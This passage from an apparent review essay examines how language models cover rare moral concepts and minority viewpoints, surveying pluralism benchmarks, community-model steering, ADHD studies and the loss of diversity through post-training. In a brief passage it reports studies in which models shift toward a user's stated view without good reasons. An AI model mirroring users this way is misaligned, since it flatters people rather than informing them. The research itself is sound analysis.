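The last step looks like the weakest. After a reviewer asked how reliable the judge was, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its errors were too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. The researchers reply that this affects all models equally, so comparisons between models remain valid. That may be true of the ranking, but a judge that accepts "he is being disrespectful" as a match for "he knows she can't afford to leave" would count the rare concept as expressed when it wasn't.

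The same reviewer asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the viewpoints in the crowd, which is difficult to arrange. They are right, and the same difficulty affects any study that asks raters whether a list is complete. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own views.

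PluralEval's main finding is that models covered fewer of the other opinions in a thread when the prompt stated the user's own. This could matter a great deal to someone who lacks a concept, because she will probably describe her situation in the usual terms. If the secretary writes that her boss is just being friendly but she wants to leave anyway, a model with this tendency is less likely to mention other interpretations than if she had only described what he did. The experiments don't test that case directly, since they used stated opinions, not misleading descriptions.

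### Comparing answers without groups

Every method so far puts opinions into groups before comparing them. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, skip this step and compare a model's outputs with individual human responses.

An embedding model first places responses with similar meanings close together. A human response counts as covered if at least one of the model's outputs lies within a certain distance, ε. In symbols,

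Coverage = |{hᵢ ∈ H : d(hᵢ, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

Here H is the set of human responses, hᵢ is one of them, M is the set of model outputs, and d(hᵢ, M) is the distance from hᵢ to the nearest output. The researchers set ε to the median distance between a human response and its 15th nearest neighbour.

In their example, people and a model list unusual uses for a rope. The four human answers are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. The two human lasso answers are similar enough for the model's one to cover both, and the swing matches exactly. The model misses the belt, so its coverage is 3/4.

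People don't cover one another's responses perfectly either, so the researchers compared each model with a second group of people who produced the same number of responses. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The table gives the average coverage.

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Models overall | People |
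|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Naming words with unrelated meanings | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The models fell furthest behind people on the responses least like what most people wrote. People's coverage of these responses also dropped, but by less. When the outputs of several models were pooled, each added model helped less than the one before. Even as the pool grew, it covered less than the second group of people, whose size stayed the same.

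The researchers then looked at what one of the models had missed in the fan fiction. The passages it covered were more likely to have familiar characters, settings and dialogue, while those it missed were more likely to have characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to be written in fragments. Results like this are useful because they show what a model leaves out, not only how much.

For rare concepts, the most interesting result in the table is that raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks, although nobody gave the models a list of the responses they were missing. Those responses were in some sense latent, and more random sampling brought them out. Dynamic Moral Profiling, by contrast, names each value in the prompt. If moral concepts behaved the same way, raising the temperature would be an easy way to surface some of them, though a user would have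 to read many answers, some of them odd.

They may not, because all three tasks are creative, and a person can think of wearing a rope as a belt without having a moral concept that other people lack. The models are also small by current standards, so a large model might cover more. Repeating the study with moral questions would require many more replies per question than most datasets contain. The Reddit dilemmas behind Dynamic Moral Profiling have about 32 judgments each. Splitting them into two groups would leave 16 in each, so the 15th nearest neighbour of any response would be the furthest one in its group.

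Comparing individual responses can still merge different viewpoints. "He should stop because it's rude" and "he should stop because she can't say no" differ in only a few words. If they lie within ε of each other, a model that writes the first also counts as covering the second.

The reference sample also misses some human responses. Yang and colleagues measure how often a response lies within ε of at least one human response in the reference set. On the three tasks, between 90% and 93% of the second group's responses did, so 7% to 10% were not close to any response from the first group. Model responses fell outside this region less often than human responses did, even at the higher temperature. Yang and colleagues suggest that model responses outside it are arguably less useful. Many of them probably are, but a concept that nobody in the sample had expressed would also fall outside it.

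### Coverage of a group's own viewpoints

A view that is rare in the whole population may be common among the people it concerns. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of adults are domestic workers, and that half of them see an employer's advances as an abuse of power over their livelihood. If nobody else holds this view, 1% of adults hold it. A sample of 60 adults would include 0.6 people with the view on average, while a sample of 60 domestic workers would include about 30. Any test using the second sample would have to count the view as one of the two or three main ones, and a model that left it out would lose a large part of its score.

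No published study seems to have run a test of this kind. In their survey of work available by October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, including OvertonBench and PluralEval. All four measured coverage against the viewpoints of a general population, and none against those of a particular country or subgroup. The survey's criteria were strict, so it may have excluded relevant work. The gap matters because a reference set drawn from the general population is most likely to lack the concepts of groups that suffer hermeneutical injustice.

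OvertonBench did compare subgroups in one respect, by checking whether the automated judge predicted ratings equally well across sexes, ethnic groups and political parties, and found only small differences. This tested the judge's accuracy, not whether the models covered the views that people in each group would have named.

Wu and Bodhwani propose giving each group *g* its own reference set, O_g(x), for a question *x*. They also warn that smaller groups yield fewer responses and less certain results. Recruiting 60 domestic workers for each question would partly solve this problem, but it would cost money.

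Someone would still have to choose the groups, and the obvious divisions may not fit the concept. The women who spoke at the Cornell activists' speak-out had many different jobs, so a study that grouped people by occupation would have separated them and might have recorded a different complaint in each group.

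## Steering a model towards a group: Modular Pluralism and the ADHD studies

Weighting views by how many people hold them puts rare views at a disadvantage. Steering avoids this, because a user who asks how a domestic worker would see her situation wants that worker's view, however few people share it, rather than the average opinion. But steering doesn't require the model to come up with a perspective, group or value itself, because somebody has to tell it which one to adopt.

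### What the user has to know

The secretary of 1974 could give a model three kinds of instruction about her supervisor, which differ in how much she already needs to know.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What it can bring out |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | "Is this an abuse of power?" | A latent concept, but only for a user who already has it |
| The group's name | "What would a domestic worker say about this?" | A concept the user lacks, if she knows who has it and the model has learned it |
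| A description | "He keeps touching me, and I can't complain because I need the job." | A concept the user lacks, even if she has no idea that anyone has it |

Naming the concept works best for the people who need it least. Even then, a model may repeat the word but use it in a different sense. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a user and a model can both use the word "fairness" but apply it to different cases.

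A user who names a group can get a concept she has never heard of. But she has to guess which group would have it, and a secretary who saw no connection between her own work and domestic work wouldn't think to name domestic workers. The model must also have learned what members of the group say about themselves. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a changed answer doesn't prove it has, because the change may rest on stereotypes.

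A description requires only the user's own experience. It is the only one of the three that could have helped someone in the position Fricker ascribes to Carmita Wood. But most research on steering uses the names of values and groups, so the evidence on those comes first.

### How Modular Pluralism brings in a community's writing

If a model knows a group mainly from what others have written about it, an obvious remedy is to add text by the group. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) do this without retraining the large model that answers the user. They train copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on writing from different communities. The default set has six community models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.

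Each community model writes a comment on the user's question. For Overton pluralism, the large model summarises all the comments in a single answer. For steerable pluralism, it picks the one that best reflects the attribute in the request and bases its answer on that comment.

For distributional pluralism, the large model answers a multiple-choice question once for each comment, which gives a list of probabilities dᵢ for each community *i*. The program then averages the lists:

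d = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and might be, for example, each party's share of registered voters.

This lets a new concept enter without anyone having to notice it in the community's writing or label it, which Dynamic Moral Profiling and survey matching don't allow. A small model trained on interviews with women like Mabel Lincoln might write as they spoke.

Feng and colleagues tested the summaries on 3,132 situations from ValuePrism, using the values that GPT-4 had listed for each. They counted a value as covered if an entailment program judged that some sentence in the answer implied GPT-4's explanation of that value. The table shows the share of values covered.

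| Large model | Alone | Asked for diverse values | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5% | 27.9% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 31.1% | 38.8% |

The much larger Llama 2 70B covered 19.3% of values alone and 36.3% with community models. These are big gains, but the absolute figures mean little because they depend on the entailment program used to measure coverage. With ChatGPT as the large model, Modular Pluralism covered 29.0% of values when measured with one program and 54.9% with another.

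More importantly, the lists are GPT-4's, so the method lets new concepts in but the test can't detect them.

The steering tests have a similar limit. In one, the large model is given a value and has to say whether that value supports a situation, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT agreed with GPT-4's labels 60.0% of the time on its own and 73.0% with a comment from a community model. That is decent evidence that ChatGPT can apply a familiar value once somebody names it.

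On OpinionQA questions, ChatGPT matched a group's most common answer 53.1% of the time with no instruction, but only 48.9% when the prompt told it to answer as a member of the group. That prompt also asked for diverse perspectives, which may have lowered the score. When ChatGPT was told the group and also had a comment to work from, it matched 56.4% of the time. Since only the most common answer counts, a view that is rare within the group can't raise the score.

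### Adding a model for Africa or Asia

The six default models learned mainly from American text, and the results reflect this. Of the seven countries that Feng and colleagues report separately, the method improved the match with survey answers most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%).

They therefore trained further community models, one per continent, on descriptions of cultural norms from CultureBank, a collection drawn from online communities. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average. Adding the African one reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The match for other countries stayed about the same.

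This experiment comes closest to supplying concepts that a system lacks, and it produced a real but modest improvement. But the researchers measured that improvement on GlobalOpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, so it shows reweighting. The African model may also have introduced concepts that the large model never used, but nobody tested for this.

Africa is also a very large community, and Akan ideas about the person would make up a small part of any collection of its norms, so a model trained on the whole collection might seldom mention them. Researchers could train a small model on Akan writing alone, ask the system Mollema's question "What gives life to the body?" with and without that model, and count how often *okra* appears. Akan speakers would then need to judge whether the answers used the concept properly. The system can already accept such a model, so most of the work would be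 collecting the text.

### Where a concept can get lost

A community's concept reaches the user only if it gets through several steps. Somebody must have written it down, which rules out much of what oral cultures know. The small model must learn it from one pass through the text, which may be enough to pick up a community's tone but not its less common ideas. The model must then use the concept in its single comment on the question. If most of the community would say something more ordinary, the model will probably generate that instead.

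The large model's summary may also leave out points from the comments. Feng and colleagues checked whether each comment implied at least one sentence of the final answer. On average 51.2% did, so nearly half the comments were missing from the answer. The check is lenient, because a comment that makes three points counts as covered even if the answer leaves out two of them.

Comments from models trained on social media made it into the summary more often than those from models trained on news (57.7% against 44.7%). Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because views on social media are more unusual. If so, a summary would be more likely to keep a point that stands out, which would help rare concepts. But social media comments may also just be easier to summarise, and the researchers didn't test their explanation.

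When the large model selects a comment, its choice depends on what it has learned about the group. Suppose the secretary asks for a domestic worker's view, and the model has to choose between a comment that the man knows she needs the job and a comment that household staff deserve respect. If it learned about domestic workers mostly from employers' writing, it may well choose the comment about respect.

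Averaging always removes the concept, whatever the community model writes. Suppose the options are "friendly" and "rude", and six communities' comments each lead the large model to give them 60% and 40%. A seventh community's comment explains that the secretary can't object without risking her job, and the large model then gives 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the average for "rude" rises from 40% to 47%, which reflects the seventh comment's influence but doesn't include its reason.

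### What happened with health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health, where disagreements often involve religion and culture. Its test of summaries used eight large post-trained models and 1,649 situations selected from ValuePrism, such as refusing a vaccination.

The results were poor. With community models, the large models' final answers covered between 15% and 25% of the listed values. Without them, the same large models covered between 23% and 41% when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt asking for a response that reflects diverse values and perspectives. All eight models did better with this sentence than with the community models, and seven did better even with neither.

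That sentence names no value and no group, so whatever it brought out was already latent in the model. So for the values on GPT-4's lists, a general request for variety often works as well as a more specific one.

Shetty and colleagues also scored the community models' comments before the large model summarised them, which shows where values were lost. Of every 100 listed values, about 48 appeared in at least one comment and only 15 to 25 in the final answer. So about 52 were missing from the comments, and the large model left out at least another 23 to 33 when summarising.

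Part of the loss in the summary may come from how it was measured. The entailment program judges one sentence at a time, so six comments have more chances to cover a value than one short summary does. Summaries averaged 5 to 11 sentences, against 11 to 18 for the answers to the one-sentence request, and the summaries often packed several arguments into one sentence. But Shetty and colleagues also report that the large model favoured comments in certain positions, so whether a concept survives may partly depend on where its comment appears in the prompt.

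The losses before the summary are just as important. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the final answer mentioned neither autonomy nor religious belief. The researchers read the community models' comments and found that none included either idea, so even a perfect summary would have lacked them. Since both are very common in medical ethics, their absence is a reason to doubt that the same models would supply uncommon ideas.

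Another check casts doubt on how much training on the communities' own writing contributed. Shetty and colleagues replaced the six trained models with six copies of Mistral 7B that lacked this training, each told to play a role such as community health worker. The role-playing models' comments covered 44.2% of the listed values, 3.6 percentage points less than the trained models' 47.8%. With ten roles, coverage rose to 49.4%.

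### Personas and named values instead of communities

Later methods drop the communities' text. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents six personas for each situation. One example is the "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian whose core value is collective wellbeing. The model then writes a comment as each persona, and a large model combines the comments as before.

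On the original ValuePrism test, with Llama 2 13B as the large model, they report coverage of 30.0% for personas and 22.2% for Modular Pluralism. But Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with the same model. Unless a difference in set-up explains the lower figure, the advantage of personas on this test is uncertain.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, go back to a list, this time of 31 values. Most are familiar from psychology and ethics, but the list also includes karma, honour, face (a person's standing in the eyes of others) and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity. The method doesn't put these names in a prompt. It changes the numbers inside the model while the model writes:

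ĥ = h + λ × v

Here *h* is the model's internal state at one point in the text, *v* is a direction that separates examples expressing the value from examples that don't, and λ sets the strength of the steering. For each question, a program picks the six most relevant values, the model writes one comment steered towards each value, and a large model combines the comments.

This partly solves the user's problem. The secretary could describe her situation and receive a comment shaped by Ubuntu without having heard of it, because the designers had already named the value. Each selected value also gets its own comment, so a rare one doesn't depend on a random draw as it does in Dynamic Moral Profiling. The method still covers only the 31 values on the list, and adding another requires a set of examples that do and don't express it.

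The table shows the percentage of listed values that each of these methods covered in VITAL's health situations, using figures from the three papers.

| Large model | Alone | One-sentence request | Modular Pluralism | Invented personas | 31 named values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
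| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The one-sentence request beats the invented personas for four of the seven models, but neither of the later papers includes it in its comparisons. Steering by named values beats the one-sentence request for all seven models, though by less than four points for five of them. The 2026 paper reuses the earlier figures for Modular Pluralism, so it isn't a new test of that method.

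The tests in the table measure how many of GPT-4's values an answer covers, and there's no reason why community writing should be the best source of those values. So the table doesn't show that community writing is useless. Its advantage, if it has one, would be in concepts that aren't on the lists.

### Three student projects on ADHD

Asking a group is a sensible way to find out whether an answer contains the group's own concepts. Three students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tried versions of this in June 2025 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that affects attention, activity and impulse control. Their bachelor's theses used very small samples, so the results are suggestive at best.

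ADHD is a medical diagnosis, but it is also partly a moral concept in the sense used here, because it affects whom people blame. Someone who is always late may seem not to care about her friends. If they understand that her lateness comes from ADHD, they have less reason to take offence and more reason to help her be on time.

Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi (2025), in *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs*, tested whether a different prompt gives a fairer explanation. The study used three questions, on education, employment and healthcare, which GPT-4o had written itself when asked for questions likely to expose this kind of injustice. One asks how untreated ADHD in childhood affects social relationships later in life. GPT-4o then answered each question in three ways:

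1. It received the question alone.
2. It first considered a broader question, such as why people in general struggle to maintain relationships.
3. It received an instruction to answer as a person who thinks slowly and carefully.

Seven adults with ADHD each read one answer of each type to a single question. They rated each answer on how understandable it was, how well its ideas fitted their experience, whether it recognised barriers such as rigid schools, and whether its tone was respectful.

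The careful persona stood out for its empathy and lack of judgment. Answers that started from a broader question gave clear practical information but sounded impassive. The plain question did about as well overall as either alternative. With only seven raters, a six-to-one preference would occur by chance one time in eight, so the study could have missed a real difference or shown a false one.

One strength of the design, which larger studies often lack, is that neither special prompt supplies any ideas about life with ADHD. If the answers had fitted people's experience much better, the model must already have had the relevant concepts. But the clearest gain was in tone. GPT-4o's answers without the special prompts may already have used most of the concepts that these seven people cared about, which would be unsurprising for a condition with large, active online forums. A study of people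 who have written less about themselves would be a harder test.

Zhang (2025), in *Unheard and Misunderstood*, looked at how models tell such stories. GPT-4o wrote first-person accounts for six invented people with different ages, genders, roles and diagnoses, and Zhang compared these accounts with Reddit posts by people with ADHD. Zhang started with several ways a story can go wrong, taken from the philosophical literature. One of them, a lack of words for the experience, isn't among the four patterns the thesis reports finding.

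The four patterns are a different problem. GPT-4o's narrators tended to treat themselves as cases to analyse, fit their lives into official diagnostic categories, and replace the way people talk with clinical language. Some of what they said also didn't come across as meaningful. If this is right, the model uses the word "ADHD" but leaves out much of what people on the forums use it to say. This resembles Medina's point that listeners can fail to take a group's style of speaking seriously.

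Zhang coded the texts alone and acknowledges in the thesis not having ADHD. A coder with ADHD might have found other patterns, or disagreed that these distort anything. The method also can't show how common the patterns are.

*Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice* (Turgut, 2025) describes an interface for users to correct a model. Turgut starts from the premise that people who lack words for an experience also struggle to explain what is wrong with an answer about it. The interface therefore presents guiding questions that move from general impressions to particular faults. It also offers categories of inaccuracy, including "other", and lets users select a passage and rewrite it.

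Eight people with ADHD gave more concrete and precise feedback with this interface than with a conventional one. Turgut didn't train a model on the feedback, so the study doesn't show that any model improved. Still, a rewritten passage records more about what the user meant than a ticked box does. A user who can't name a concept may be able to correct a sentence that misdescribes her life, and someone reading many such corrections might notice what they have in common.

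### From a description to a word

The people in these studies knew they had ADHD, and the questions mentioned it by name. Turgut gives the harder case of a boy in a village whose parents and teachers call him lazy because they have no way of understanding ADHD. He can't ask about the condition or how other people with it see their lives, but he could type, "I want to do my homework but I can't start, and everyone says I'm lazy."

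There is good reason to think a model could help him. Zhang notes that people in online ADHD communities often write "My life finally makes sense!" when they discover the concept, usually after years of blaming themselves. Many such posts presumably describe the same troubles the boy has and mention ADHD by name, so a model trained on them could learn to connect the two.

A reverse dictionary, which finds a word from its definition, performs a similar but much easier task, because whoever writes a definition knows which features matter. Someone who lacks the concept may leave out the most telling detail or describe everything in terms of the wrong concept, as the boy does when he repeats that he is lazy.

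That last difficulty may be serious. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that models trained on human preferences tend to mirror the user's views. In their small test (198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o), both models shifted towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for the change. PluralEval similarly found that models mention fewer alternatives once a user has stated an opinion. If models also mirror users' descriptions of themselves, a boy who says he is lazy could get tips on self-discipline.

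A direct test would need descriptions from people who didn't yet have the word for what they were describing. Researchers could ask newly diagnosed people for diary entries or messages from before the diagnosis, rather than asking adults with ADHD to recall their childhood, which they would describe with the diagnosis in mind. The researchers would give each text to a model and count how often it suggested ADHD. They would need an equal number of texts from people whose troubles had other causes, since a model that always suggested ADHD would otherwise get a perfect score.

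A useful test would give the model each description twice, once as written and once without phrases such as "I'm just lazy". If the model used the term much more often for the edited version, the concept would be latent but hard to reach for the people who had most thoroughly accepted the wrong one. People with ADHD should also read the explanations that came with the term, because Zhang's results suggest that a model can give the right name but describe the condition only as a clinician would.

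The same design would work for a concept like financial abuse, using messages that people wrote before they learned the term. It wouldn't work for a concept that nobody has named, because there is no correct word to count. Researchers could instead ask the model to describe the experience and show the description to other people in similar situations. If many of them recognised their own lives in it and hadn't been able to say it before, the model would have helped to articulate something new.

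## Suppressed or never learned: comparing base and post-trained models

Suppose Turgut's village boy tells a model that he can't start his homework, and the model gives him tips on self-discipline. The model may have learned a lot about ADHD but seldom mention it in reply to a message like his. In that case the concept is latent, and a method that only changes how likely each answer is could help him. If the model never learned the concept, such a method can't bring it out. A gap like this is very unlikely for ADHD but quite possible for the Akan concept *sunsum*.

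Users can't tell from a model's answers whether post-training suppressed a moral concept or the model never learned it. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the post-trained model with its base model, then naming the concept and checking whether the post-trained model can apply it to a new case.

| Base model, no hint | Post-trained model, no hint | Post-trained model, once someone names the concept | Likely explanation |
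|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes uses it | Almost never uses it | Applies it correctly | Latent, because post-training suppressed it |
| Almost never uses it | Almost never uses it | Applies it correctly | Latent from the start |
| Almost never uses it | Almost never uses it | At most recites a definition | Absent |

Most of the research covers only the first two columns.

### Longer answers that combine several views

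*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind. Its main models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are now long out of date. The prompts were 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open requests, such as how to manage one's time.

Post-training made Llama 2's answers more alike. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means they used exactly the same words. But the answers also grew from an average of 37 words to 412, and they presented both sides much more often, whereas the base model usually argued for yes or for no. A reader might need several of the base model's answers to find what one post-trained answer contained.

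Lake and colleagues checked whether anything useful had disappeared by having GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the post-trained answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that were least covered tended to be unhelpful, and some were stray computer code. Lake and colleagues conclude that filtering out poor material and combining several views "largely" explain the lost variety, but they don't give a percentage.

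This is reassuring about common views, but the test could easily have missed a rare concept. It used five base answers per question, so a concept that appears once in 1,000 answers had a 0.5% chance of being among them. The test also relied on GPT-4 to judge what was helpful. GPT-4 is also post-trained, and may have rated unusual considerations lower for the same reason that it seldom produces them.

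In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tested whether post-trained models produce anything that base models can't. They showed a base model some of the post-trained model's answers to other questions and a summary of the post-trained model's answer to the current one. Of the base model's five attempts, they used the one closest to the post-trained answer. On the open requests, its overlap with the post-trained answer was 0.33, almost the same as the overlap between two post-trained answers (0.34). On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

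The summary gave the base model a rough outline of what to write, so the result doesn't show what the model would have produced without it. Still, the result fits the idea that post-training mostly selects from what a base model can already do. If so, a concept absent from the base model will usually be absent from the chatbot too. Lake and colleagues note that their study doesn't cover information missing from base models, which they consider a crucial reason why some cultures' perspectives are underrepresented.

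### Climate solutions before and after post-training

Measuring how much variety a model lost doesn't show which ideas were lost. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) tracks individual topics in models' answers about how to deal with climate change. The topics are policy ideas and technologies, but the same method would work for moral concepts.

The study tested eight families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Mistral, Apertus, and two generations each of Gemma and Qwen. It compared base models of roughly 8 billion parameters with post-trained versions of similar size and with larger post-trained models. Each model received 64 differently worded prompts, each repeated 50 times. A typical prompt asked for a one-sentence description of "the most promising concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis".

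GPT-5-mini then extracted about 95,600 distinct key terms from the answers. A program clustered a random 12,000 of them, and the researchers revised the clusters by hand into 48 named topics. Another program assigned each remaining term to the topic with the most similar terms. In a manual check, nearly nine in ten of these assignments were correct.

The base models gave the most varied answers, and the larger post-trained models had less variety than the smaller ones. Post-training made renewable energy much more prominent. It reduced mentions of nuclear energy, alternative economic systems, and what Peter and colleagues call socio-political approaches, such as collective action and systemic change. In one example, the base version of Gemma 2 called for a transformation of society and said climate change was also "a social and economic justice problem", while the post-trained version recommended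 renewable energy and carbon capture.

Peter and colleagues found the same narrowing in a smaller study of poverty and homelessness, though different topics became more or less common. The table gives some effects for the larger post-trained models as changes in the odds, which are the chance that an answer mentions a topic divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column applies each change to a topic that a base model mentions in 10% of its answers, a figure chosen only for illustration.

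| Topic | Change in the odds | A topic at 10% would move to |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 45 times higher | 83% |
| Universal basic income | 27 times higher | 75% |
| Retraining workers | 11 times higher | 55% |
| Reform of landlordship | 22 times lower | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | 27 times lower | 0.4% |

Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but only its odds rose that much. In the example, it would appear about eight times as often. The falls are larger. A topic that came up in one answer in ten would now come up in at most one in 200. Basic income is a fairly radical proposal, so post-training doesn't simply remove radical ideas.

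This is good evidence of suppression, because the base models produced these ideas without a hint, and the post-trained models, made from the same base models or larger ones in the same family, mostly stopped. It also supports Pock and colleagues' view that post-training chisels away at what a base model has learned, at least for policy ideas.

However, the study may overstate the loss. Lake and colleagues found that post-trained models make up for some lost variety by writing longer answers, but the models in this study could write only one sentence. A post-trained model that mentions only solar power in that sentence might also discuss landlords, pensions and collective action if it had a page. The base models also received a slightly different prompt, because they continue a text instead of following an instruction.

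Every prompt contained the word "concrete", which some models evidently interpreted as the building material. In a published example, a model asked for "the best concrete approach" to climate sustainability began by listing zero-carbon concrete mixes and cement substitutes. "Low-carbon concrete" is also among the typical terms for one of the 48 topics. This misreading probably doesn't explain why political ideas disappeared.

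### What a specialised model and brainstorming restored

Peter and colleagues also tested four newer models that are fast and relatively cheap: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. These mostly followed the same pattern, often more strongly, but they mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear power more than the older post-trained models did. Post-training therefore doesn't inevitably suppress mentions of nuclear power.

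ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, gave the most varied answers of the post-trained models, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models, though it still neglected some topics, especially alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this variety as support for having many specialised models instead of a few general ones. But they didn't test ClimateGPT's own base model, so the variety may have had causes other than specialised training.

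The four newer models also received a brainstorming prompt. Each model first listed 15 ideas, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then answered the original question in a sentence. Renewable energy and energy efficiency became a little less dominant, and some of the neglected topics recovered slightly. But alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches stayed close to zero, and clean transport became rarer.

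Peter and colleagues scored only the final sentence, to keep the comparison fair, which may explain the apparent failure. A rare idea could have appeared among the 15 and been dropped when the model had to choose the best. The people who most need a rare concept would do better to read the list. Scoring the lists as well would have shown whether brainstorming fails to bring out the suppressed ideas or the model discards them in the last step.

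### Why familiar answers win

Post-training can suppress a concept even if nobody objects to it. One explanation, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Verbalized Sampling*, is that raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They found that in 6,874 pairs of answers judged equally correct, raters tended to call the more typical answer (the one a base model gave a higher probability) more helpful.

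For answers of equal merit, their theory predicts that post-training changes the probability of an answer *y* as follows:

p_post(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. If raters have any such preference, γ is greater than 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

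The effect on a rare concept is severe. Suppose γ is 2 and a base model gives the secretary of 1974 three answers about her supervisor, with the invented probabilities below. Each probability is squared, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Answer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| He is flirting | 70% | 84.6% |
| He has bad manners | 29.9% | 15.4% |
| He is abusing his power over her job | 0.1% | 0.00017% |

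The rare answer is now nearly 600 times rarer, although the raters thought it just as good as the others. In principle a method could undo this by taking square roots. But the square root of zero is zero, so the same method can't restore an answer that the base model would never give. (Real models give every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means no more often than nonsense.)

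### Methods that restore variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers, with the probability of each, instead of just one. When the researchers asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three of its attempts opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, its stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a disc jockey collapsing mid-song.

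Verbalized Sampling raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. When the post-trained model Tulu 3 70B wrote poems, it kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The larger models tested gained more than the smaller ones.

It isn't clear how much the probabilities contribute. People rated the variety of the jokes 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model wrote five jokes at once, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. For stories, asking for five made almost no difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6% of the correct answers to simple questions, and the other prompt covered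 92.8%.

The most useful feature for rare concepts may be the option to ask only for unlikely answers, for example five with a probability below 10% each. The secretary could ask for five less common ways to understand her supervisor's behaviour. Unlike Dynamic Moral Profiling, this doesn't require anyone to name the concept first.

But Zhang and colleagues didn't test for new moral concepts. They measured the diversity of creative writing by how far apart the texts were in meaning, and two stories can be far apart without either containing an unfamiliar idea. For factual questions, they counted how many of the answers on a fixed list the model gave. Someone could test for new concepts in an afternoon by putting the secretary's question to a model both ways and comparing the concepts in the two sets of answers.

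*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model instead. It trains base models on over 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems in the same form. The models learn to predict each task's outputs from a description and from other outputs in random order. Because the model can't predict exactly which output comes next, it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible ones.

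Sorensen and colleagues also measured how well models adapt to examples in the prompt, which matters for concepts a model never learned because somebody has to explain them. Ordinary instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. But on tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. They suggest that tuning may give models strong expectations that a few examples can't easily override. If so, a chatbot might learn less than its base model would when a user explains how her community understands something. This is only a guess, because their tasks didn't include that kind of explanation.

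Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched or beat the accuracy of their base models in 13 of 15 comparisons on new tasks. Sorensen and colleagues also report that the method often widens the range of outputs. They measured range on 22 tasks by counting how many different valid outputs a model gave in 100 attempts. A program checks validity, so someone must define a valid answer in advance, which is hard to do for a moral concept that nobody expected.

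Newer work often tests variety on tasks whose answers are easy to check. *PRISM* (2026), for example, describes a way to make models produce varied outputs on demand and reports that the method preserved diversity while models trained on mathematics and code.

### Three thousand answers

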